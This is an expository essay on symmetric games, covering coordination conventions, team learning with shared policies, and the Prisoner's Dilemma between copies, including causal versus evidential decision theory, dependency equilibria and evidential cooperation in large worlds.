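Players can also match sooner if they remember the previous round. In the repeated colour game, players who want to match on yellow, blue or green, the three best-paid colours, would need three rounds on average if they chose afresh at random each time. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that, after a mismatch, each player should either repeat their own colour or copy the other's, with equal probability. They then choose between only two colours, which cuts the average to two and a third rounds.

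Goyal and Janssen object that players who succeed once still don't know what to do next. After (A, B), they can keep their actions, or they can swap and play (B, A). Either rule works if both players follow it, but if one keeps and the other swaps, they match again. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics accept the point and suggest that players may regard an action they have already used as the more obvious choice. The players still need a shared expectation about how to use the past, which is a milder form of the original problem.

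V. Bhaskar shows in *Breaking the Symmetry* that a conflict of interest can help such pairs. Suppose that when the players choose different actions, the one who chose A gets 3 and the other gets 1. They play twice, and if they choose the same action in the first round, they use the symmetric mixed equilibrium in the second, which gives each 0.75 on average.

If a first-round success fixes the roles, the player who chose A gets 3 in both rounds and the other gets 1 in both. Each player therefore tries hard to be the one who chooses A, and they often choose the same action. If they swap roles after a success, each gets 4 in total, so neither minds which role comes first.

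| After a success in the first round | Chance of choosing A in the first round | Chance of differing in the first round | Average total for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep their actions** | 81% | 31% | 1.76 |
| **Both swap** | 50% | 50% | 2.38 |

When the players' interests coincide exactly, keeping and swapping are equally good. When their interests conflict, both players prefer in advance to swap, which gives each a reason to expect the other to do so. Bhaskar finds that when the conflict is slight, there is often a unique best convention, which treats the players equally.

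Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2010) show that symmetric rules of this kind can produce every feasible combination of payoffs in a repeated symmetric game, but that some of these combinations can't arise in equilibrium. The usual folk theorem, which says that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each more than they could secure alone, doesn't hold for these rules.

History also matters in experiments on market entry. John Duffy and Ed Hopkins (2005) had groups of six play an entry game 100 times, with room for two entrants. Learning theory predicts that such groups will eventually split into players who always enter and players who always stay out. Subjects who received minimal information began to approach such an equilibrium only near the end. Those who could see what each of the others had done reached it much sooner. Existing models of learning did not predict this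 effect, but it makes sense if players need to recognise who has taken which role.

### A poll that breaks a tie

Chance can also give people something to follow when they don't know one another. Kuzmics and Rodenburger (2019), in *A case of evolutionarily stable attainable equilibrium in the laboratory*, reanalyse a voting experiment that Robert Forsythe and colleagues published in 1993. In each of 24 rounds, the experimenters divided 28 subjects at random into two groups of 14. Each group elected one of three candidates, and subjects received these payments:

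| Voters | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 supporters of A** | $1.20 | $0.90 | $0.20 |
| **4 supporters of B** | $0.90 | $1.20 | $0.20 |
| **6 supporters of C** | $0.40 | $0.40 | $1.40 |

The eight supporters of A and B can beat C if they all vote for the same candidate, but the two camps disagree about which one. The camps are different types under the exchange test because they have different favourites. But if we also exchange the names of A and B, the camps become interchangeable. In an equilibrium that respects this symmetry, both camps vote for their own favourite with the same probability.

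The ballot always listed A first, so all eight could have coordinated by voting for the first name, but they hardly used the order. Supporters of A voted for their favourite 56% of the time and supporters of B 54% of the time. A statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the two groups behaved the same way (p = 0.84). C won 42 of the 48 elections.

The observed probability fits the theory less well. In the only symmetric equilibrium that is evolutionarily stable, the eight vote for their own favourite 66% of the time. Subjects who voted for A or B chose their own favourite 57% of the time, and the difference is too large to be chance. Kuzmics and Rodenburger can match the 57% by assuming that subjects valued the $0.90 as if it were about $1.07, perhaps because they disliked risk or cared about coordinating. Since Kuzmics and Rodenburger chose the $1.07 to fit the data, the match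 is weak evidence on its own.

A second session, in which another 28 subjects held an opinion poll before each election, provides a fairer test. When A or B led the other in the poll, that candidate won 31 of 37 elections. When they tied, C won 10 of 11. C's victories fell from 42 in the first session to 16. With the value of $1.07 from the first session, the theory also fits how supporters of A and B answered the poll (p = 0.78).

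The poll works like the first rounds of Haller and Crawford's game. Voters who treat A and B alike produce an uneven result by chance, which everyone can then see and act on. The experiment had only one session of 28 people for each version, so it supports general conclusions only weakly.

### Signals that do not tell the players apart

Voters who want to match each other can all vote for the leader in a poll. A public announcement doesn't help players who want to differ if both react to it in the same way. A traffic light helps because it shows green to one driver and red to the other. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, in which a device recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. In our game, a device that chooses at random between (A, B) and (B, A) gives each player a payoff of 1.

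But this device is designed to give the two players different signals. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo ask in *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* what players can achieve with signals that don't distinguish between them. For example, each player might look at the sky and forecast tomorrow's weather. Their forecasts are related because they are predicting the same weather, but they can differ because each player may make a different error.

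An exchangeable equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent and have the same probabilities, given the hidden state of the world.

These signals don't help in our game. In any state of the world, each player chooses A with the same probability p, so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most 1/2 in every state, and therefore on average. The coin toss is the only exchangeable equilibrium. In any symmetric two-player game with two actions, no exchangeable equilibrium has a higher payoff than the best symmetric Nash equilibrium.

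We can reach the same conclusion by imagining that the players come from a larger pool. Suppose every pair of people in the pool would always differ. If we ask three of them for their choices, at least two must give the same answer, because there are only two actions. So no symmetric arrangement can make every pair differ once the pool has three people. The best a pool of N people can do, when N is even, is for half to choose A and half B. A random pair then differs with probability N/(2(N − 1)):

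| People in the pool | Highest chance that a random pair differs |
|---|---|
| **2** | 100% |
| **4** | 67% |
| **12** | 55% |
| **100** | 51% |

Shared signals can help when there are three actions. In another of the paper's examples, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Play 2** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
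| **Play 3** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the best symmetric Nash equilibria, both players choose action 2 or both choose action 3, and each gets a payoff of 1. Their total payoff would be higher if one chose action 1 and the other chose action 2, since the payoffs would then be 1 and 2. But a player who expects the other to choose action 2 nearly all the time, and action 1 occasionally, would also rather choose action 2.

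Now let the hidden state be "two" with probability 5/7 and "three" with probability 2/7. With probability 1/8, each player independently receives the recommendation to play 1, and otherwise the recommendation to play the number of the state. A player who is told to play 1 doesn't know the state. Playing 2 would be better in state "two" but much worse in state "three", and its average payoff is 7/8, the same as for playing 1. The player is therefore willing to follow the recommendation, and the average payoff is 17/16. A device that could assign the players different actions would raise it to 3/2.

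### Teams with one shared payoff

In our game, both players always receive the same payoff, so they are a team. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. Everyone gets a ride if the taxis choose different groups, but one group is stranded if they choose the same one.

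A symmetric profile is locally best if the team can't raise its payoff by a small change that keeps the strategies of equal players identical to each other. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such profile is a Nash equilibrium. This means that if no small change of this kind raises the payoff, no change by a single player does either, however large.

To prove it, suppose one player could switch to some action and raise the team's payoff by g. Instead, let each of the n players of that type switch to the action with a tiny probability ε.

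- The chance that exactly one of them switches is about nε, and the team then gains g on average.
- The chance that two or more switch is proportional to ε², so the effect is negligible when ε is small enough, even if it is harmful.

The team therefore gains about nεg, and the original profile was not locally best.

For example, suppose both players in our game choose A with probability 0.3. They differ 42% of the time. If one of them always chose A, they would differ 70% of the time, which would raise the payoff by 0.28. If each player instead switches to A with probability 0.01 and otherwise keeps the original strategy, the payoff rises by roughly 2 × 0.01 × 0.28. Repeating such small changes keeps raising the payoff until both players choose A with probability 1/2.

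A team with finitely many actions always has a best symmetric profile, so the theorem also provides a proof that such teams have a symmetric equilibrium, without the fixed-point theorems that Nash used. (With infinitely many actions there may be no best symmetric profile, as in Fey's game where both players receive the larger number.)

The converse is false. If each group of passengers is so large that it needs both taxis, the taxis do best by making the same choice. The coin toss is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst symmetric profile.

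### When two members change together

The theorem protects the team only against changes by one member. If both players in our game choose A with probability 1/2, neither can improve matters alone, because the other's coin makes every choice equally good. But if one raises the probability to 0.6 and the other lowers it to 0.4, they differ 52% of the time. In general, if the players add x and y to their probabilities, the payoff becomes

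1/2 − 2xy.

If only one player changes, x or y is zero and the payoff stays the same. The payoff falls when both change in the same direction and rises when they change in opposite directions. The coin toss is therefore the best symmetric profile, but small asymmetric changes can improve on it.

Emmons and colleagues prove that this is typical. Apart from degenerate games, such as those where the players randomise but their choices don't affect the payoff, a locally best symmetric profile withstands small joint changes exactly when nobody randomises. In a two-player game, a change by one randomising player has no effect on its own, so any effect comes from the two players' changes together, and if that effect is a loss, reversing one of the changes turns it into a gain.

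A pure symmetric profile can be stable even if a better asymmetric one exists. Suppose ten robots each choose a, b or c. They receive 1 if all choose a, 1.1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. If each robot tries for the 1.1 by choosing b with probability 0.1 and c with probability 0.9, they succeed 39% of the time and average 0.43. The best shared strategy is for all to choose a, and no small change by any group of robots improves on it.

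To measure how common instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. They searched for the best symmetric profile in each game 20 times, using two learning methods. When payoffs were random, the best profile they found involved mixing in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game, so small joint changes could improve it. When the highest payoffs always came from choosing the same action, the best profile they found never involved mixing. Real teams may resemble either kind of game, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice.

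The result matters for AI because developers often train a team of agents with one shared policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. Sharing makes training easier, since all the agents' experience improves the same policy. If training reaches a locally best policy, retraining one agent alone can't improve the team's performance, so developers would have to change at least two agents together.

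This guarantee requires training to reach a local optimum, and it covers agents that can move a small amount of probability to any single action. It holds approximately if the agents' payoffs differ slightly or the policy is slightly off the optimum. Training may also reach a local optimum that is far from the best shared policy.

The theorem also extends to several competing teams, such as rival taxi companies. If each team's shared strategy is locally best against the other teams' strategies, no member of any team can gain by deviating alone. *DelAC* (2026) develops a learning method for games between such teams, building on the fact that these games have an equilibrium in which all members of a team use the same strategy.

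Agents that share a policy can still act differently when they observe different things. If one taxi is near the station and the other near the office, the same policy can send each to the nearer group of passengers. Their positions then serve as roles, like those of owner and intruder, and the team can receive the full payoff without anyone numbering the taxis.

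## The Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one player

When all members of a team receive the same payoff, the best strategy they can share is an equilibrium. This isn't true when each player has a separate payoff, even if the players are exact copies. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect.

| Payoff to the player on the left | Other cooperates | Other defects |
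|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defects** | 5 | 1 |

A player gets 2 more by defecting than by cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It is symmetric, but each player gets 1, when each would get 3 if both cooperated.

### The argument from identical reasoning

If two players think exactly the same way about the same game, they will reach the same conclusion. Either both will cooperate and get 3 each, or both will defect and get 1 each. Since 3 is better, it seems they should cooperate.

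In 1966, the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport argued that because the game is symmetric, the rational choice must be the same for both players, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had helped make defection the orthodox answer, according to Public Books' *Can Game Theory Combat Discrimination?*, and Rapoport disagreed with them.

The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended another version in 1977 and 1985, and *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) examines it. Davis's version relies on the principle that people in the same decision situation act in the same way, which Spohn calls the mirror principle in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007). Because the game is symmetric, both players are in the same situation. If they believe the principle, they can rule out the two outcomes in which only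 one of them defects. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, compares the players to two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither influences the other. In the same way, if reasoning leads one player to cooperate, it should lead every equally rational player to do the same.

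Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, with the payoffs above in dollars. Each friend chose once, and that choice was played against each of the other nineteen. If all had cooperated, each would have received $57, and if all had defected, $19. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Two of the friends picked at random would have made the same choice 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. One cooperator had chosen by tossing a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector.

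The experiment is good evidence that clever people with the same payoffs don't necessarily reason alike. It doesn't settle what true copies should do.

### What a choice causes and what it indicates

The usual objection, which the economist Ken Binmore has pressed, is that the two players will choose alike, but a change by one would not change the other's choice. If both copies are going to cooperate, either of them would get 5 by defecting alone. Neither will do so, but to find out whether cooperating is a best reply, we have to ask what would happen if one did. Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's friends, defected because, he said, "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does."

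The disagreement is about whether to evaluate an action by what it causes, with the other player's choice held fixed, or by what it indicates about that choice.

| How a copy evaluates its actions | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **By what they cause, if the other copy will cooperate** | 3 | 5 |
| **By what they cause, if the other copy will defect** | 0 | 1 |
| **By what they indicate** | 3 | 1 |

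Philosophers call these approaches causal and evidential decision theory. They also conflict in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expects you to also take a second box, which always holds a small sum. Taking both boxes adds the small sum whatever the predictor did, but taking only the closed box is a sign that the large sum is there. Fourny (2017) notes that taking both agrees with Nash's approach, in which a choice is independent of what has already happened. The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies is a Newcomb problem for both players, because each copy's choice serves as a prediction of the other's.

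Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic explains how choices can match without contact, but it doesn't show which choice is right. Both children write 39 because it is the correct answer, not because they would benefit if everyone wrote it. If defecting is correct, perfect reasoners will all defect. In Rapoport's essay *Prisoner's Dilemma*, for example, the second prisoner reasons exactly as the first does, and both confess. Spohn makes a similar criticism of the mirror principle. He accepts Davis's conclusion but finds the argument "too quick", because mutual defection satisfies the principle too.

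The two approaches agree when one person chooses for both players. A programmer who writes a single program for two machines causes both actions, and so should make the program cooperate. A programmer who controls only one machine, and cannot affect the other's program, gets a higher payoff for that machine by making it defect. The difficult case is a machine that decides for itself and knows the other runs the same program.

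In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) lists several theories under which such a machine should cooperate, including evidential decision theory and functional decision theory. In functional decision theory, an agent asks what its decision procedure should output wherever that procedure is running.

### The same action or the same probabilities

If two machines run the same randomising program, they always make the same choice when they receive the same random numbers, but may choose differently when each draws its own.

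Suppose both players cooperate with probability p and draw independently. Each then expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

This increases throughout the range from p = 0 to p = 1, so the best common strategy is to cooperate with certainty, which gives a payoff of 3.

If a lone defector gets 8 instead of 5, the average payoff is 1 + 6p − 4p². It is highest at p = 3/4, where each player expects 3.25. They now do better by sometimes defecting, because in 37.5% of cases exactly one of them defects and gets 8. Machines that receive the same random numbers always make the same choice, so the most they can each get is 3.

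The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the general condition. If mutual cooperation gives each player at least the average of the payoffs to a lone defector and a lone cooperator, the players cannot both do better by randomising independently. That average is 2.5 in the first game and 4 in the second.

Neither of these best common strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In the first game, a player whose rival always cooperates can get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. In the second game, a player whose rival cooperates with probability 3/4 gets 2.25 by cooperating and 6.25 by defecting, so switching from the common strategy to always defecting raises the player's payoff from 3.25 to 6.25.

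The same gap appears in other games with separate payoffs, including two from earlier sections:

| Game | Symmetric equilibrium | Best common strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | Swerve with probability 0.9, for −0.1 | Always swerve, for 0 |
| **Two weak firms, with both strong firms in the market** | Enter with probability 1/2, for 0 | Enter with probability 1/4, for 0.125 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, lone defector gets 5** | Always defect, for 1 | Always cooperate, for 3 |
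| **Prisoner's Dilemma, lone defector gets 8** | Always defect, for 1 | Cooperate with probability 3/4, for 3.25 |

The gap exists because a player who deviates alone doesn't bear the harm to the other player. Suppose both players in the first Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate, and then both start to defect with a tiny probability ε. Each gains about 2ε from their own defections and loses about 3ε from the other's. A player who deviates alone gets the gain without the loss. In a team, a player who deviates alone shares any loss they cause the others.

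An example by Hofstadter shows how much independent draws can matter. Twenty people who cannot communicate may each send a telegram. If exactly one does, that person wins a billion dollars; otherwise, nobody wins. If all twenty take the same action, nobody wins. But if each rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only on a 1, somebody wins about 38% of the time.

Those who roll another number have no chance of winning unless they break the rule, so they may be tempted to send a telegram. Hofstadter replies that people who would ignore the die never really decided to follow it. And if all twenty reason the same way, they will all ignore the die and nobody will win.

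### Dependency equilibria

*Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn, 2003) introduced an equilibrium concept in which one player's choice can be evidence about another's. Nash equilibrium excludes this because it assumes that choices that don't cause one another aren't evidence about one another either, as Spohn and Radzvilas point out in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*.

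The definition starts with a joint distribution p, which gives a probability to every pair of actions. The value of player 1's action a is the average payoff

Σ p(b | a) u(a, b),

where the sum is over player 2's actions b, u is player 1's payoff, and p(b | a) is the probability of b given that player 1 chooses a. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest value for that player.

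Here is one for the game in which a lone defector gets 5:

| Probability of each outcome | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1/7 | 3/7 |

A player who cooperates meets a cooperator with probability 2/3, so cooperating is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2. A player who defects meets a cooperator with probability 1/4, so defecting is worth 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. The two actions are equally good, although the distribution is not a Nash equilibrium.

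It is not a correlated equilibrium either, because a player told to cooperate would gain by defecting, whatever the other player was told. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only correlated equilibrium.

The definition needs an addition for actions with zero probability. If both players are certain to cooperate, the conditional probabilities given defection are undefined. Spohn therefore looks at distributions that give every outcome a positive probability and approach the original one. For example, suppose mutual defection has probability 1% and each of the two unequal outcomes has probability 0.01%. A defector then meets another defector about 99% of the time, so defecting is worth 1.04, while cooperating is worth almost 3. If the probabilities of the unequal outcomes keep shrinking faster than that of mutual defection, these values approach 1 and 3, so mutual cooperation is a dependency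 equilibrium.

This test is permissive because it requires only that *some* suitable sequence exist. Spohn shows that every Nash equilibrium passes, and so does every pure profile that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation. The concept explains how two copies could rationally cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

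A dependency equilibrium also does not require identical players to choose the same action. In the game where two players want to choose different actions, (A, B) is a Nash equilibrium and therefore a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein proves that if the players' choices are independent at every step of the sequence, only Nash equilibria can be dependency equilibria.

Spohn had thought of the concept 24 years before the 2007 paper but put it aside because it seemed to require each action to cause the other. He now argues that the two decisions can have a common cause. The players can then either preserve the link between their decisions and cooperate, or break it and defect.

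A common cause would explain why the choices match, but a causal decision theorist could accept this explanation and still defect. To answer that objection, Spohn needs a broader theory in which players also reason about what causes their own decisions, but the 2007 paper only outlines this theory.

### Players who can never meet

Treutlein uses dependency equilibria to study evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that agents in distant parts of the universe might benefit by taking one another's values into account, even though they can never interact. If they reason similarly, each agent's decision to compromise is evidence that others will compromise too.

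In the model, chance gives each player a type, which describes the player's values and circumstances. Types are private in Harsanyi's sense, meaning that players know only their own. Each player's payoff is a sum of contributions, one from each player including themselves, that depend only on types and actions.

In Treutlein's example, there are two types, and every combination of types is equally likely. A player can compromise or be selfish, with these effects:

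| | Contribution to each player of the same type, including oneself | Contribution to each player of the other type |
|---|---|---|
| **Compromise** | 2 | 2 |
| **Be selfish** | 3 | 0 |

If the players choose independently, being selfish always raises a player's payoff by 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone is selfish. With two players, each then has an expected payoff of 3 + 1/2 × 3 = 4.5.

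To look for other dependency equilibria, Treutlein considers only distributions in which players of the same type always act alike. Let c be the probability that a player of the other type compromises if this player does, and d the probability if this player is selfish. With two players, the values are:

- **Compromise:** 2 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2c = 3 + c
- **Be selfish:** 3 + 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 2d = 4.5 + d

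Compromising is worth at most 4 and being selfish is worth at least 4.5, so nobody compromises in equilibrium. The other player has the same type half the time, and two players of the same type do better if both are selfish.

With ten players, each has nine others. Compromising is worth 11 + 9c and being selfish is worth 16.5 + 9d. If everyone's choices are perfectly linked, c is 1 and d is 0, so the values are 20 and 16.5, and universal compromise is an equilibrium. (Treutlein's formulas give 22 and 18 because they count ten other players instead of nine, but the conclusion is the same.) A player still gives up only 1 by compromising, but the choice is now evidence about nine others instead of one. Universal compromise remains an equilibrium under a weaker link between the types if c exceeds d by about 0.61.

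### Is acting alike a result or an assumption?

Treutlein proves that in the Nash equilibria of this model, players of the same type act alike if each type has a single best action for its own values. The other players' choices add to a player's payoff but don't affect which action is best, so every player of a type takes that type's best action.

For dependency equilibria, acting alike is an assumption, which Treutlein adopts "for simplicity" in the example. In a later version of the model, Treutlein calls it plausible because players of the same type have the same information, and because they probably have to choose alike to reach an outcome that nobody could improve without harming someone else. These are reasons to focus on symmetric equilibria, but they don't rule out asymmetric ones.

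The two-player result depends on this assumption. Suppose everyone expects compromise, and a selfish choice would be evidence that a player of the *other* type is selfish too. Suppose also that it would be no evidence about a player of the same type. A selfish player then expects 3 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 4, and a player who compromises expects 2 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2 = 4. Universal compromise is therefore a dependency equilibrium after all.

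These beliefs are strange, because they imply that a player's choice is stronger evidence about what players with different values will do than about what players with the same values will do. We can exclude them with a weaker assumption than Treutlein's. We only need to assume that a player's compromising raises the probability that another player compromises by at least as much when the two are of the same type as when they are of different types. With two players, being selfish is then always better, even if players of the same type often act differently.

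### Near-copies

Two players can have the same type without being copies. Hofstadter's friends all had the same payoffs, yet fourteen defected and six cooperated. Conversely, two players who reason identically have different types if their payoffs differ by even a thousandth, so a rule that players of the same type choose alike does not link their choices. The evidential argument depends on how well one player's choice predicts another's, which is a matter of degree.

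*A Case for Cooperation*, a LessWrong post, starts with clones and goes on to players whose strategies are only partly correlated. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the second player matches the first player's action with probability q, whether the first cooperates or defects. The first player's expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. If a lone defector gets 8 instead of 5, q must be above 80%.

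With many players, a much weaker link between their choices can be enough to make compromising worthwhile. In Treutlein's example, suppose compromising raises the probability that each other player compromises by k, whatever their type. This is worth k/2 on average for each other player, and compromising gives up 1, so with n players it is worthwhile if k is above 2/(n − 1). That is about 22% with ten players and 2% with 101. Treutlein treats partial similarity as uncertainty about whether another player uses the same decision procedure, so k can be the probability that they do. A causal decision theorist would be selfish at any value of k, because no player in the model can affect another's choice.

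Similar reasoning can also undermine cooperation that would otherwise be stable. In a game that the logician Bob Wolf suggested to Hofstadter, twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Nobody pushing is a Nash equilibrium, so the players don't need evidential reasoning to justify holding back.

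But a player who feels a slight temptation to push may conclude that the other nineteen feel it too. If each of them has only a 12% chance of pushing, the chance that none pushes is about 9%. Holding back is then worth $88 on average, so pushing is better. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and thinks that quick reasoners may be more vulnerable to it than slow ones.
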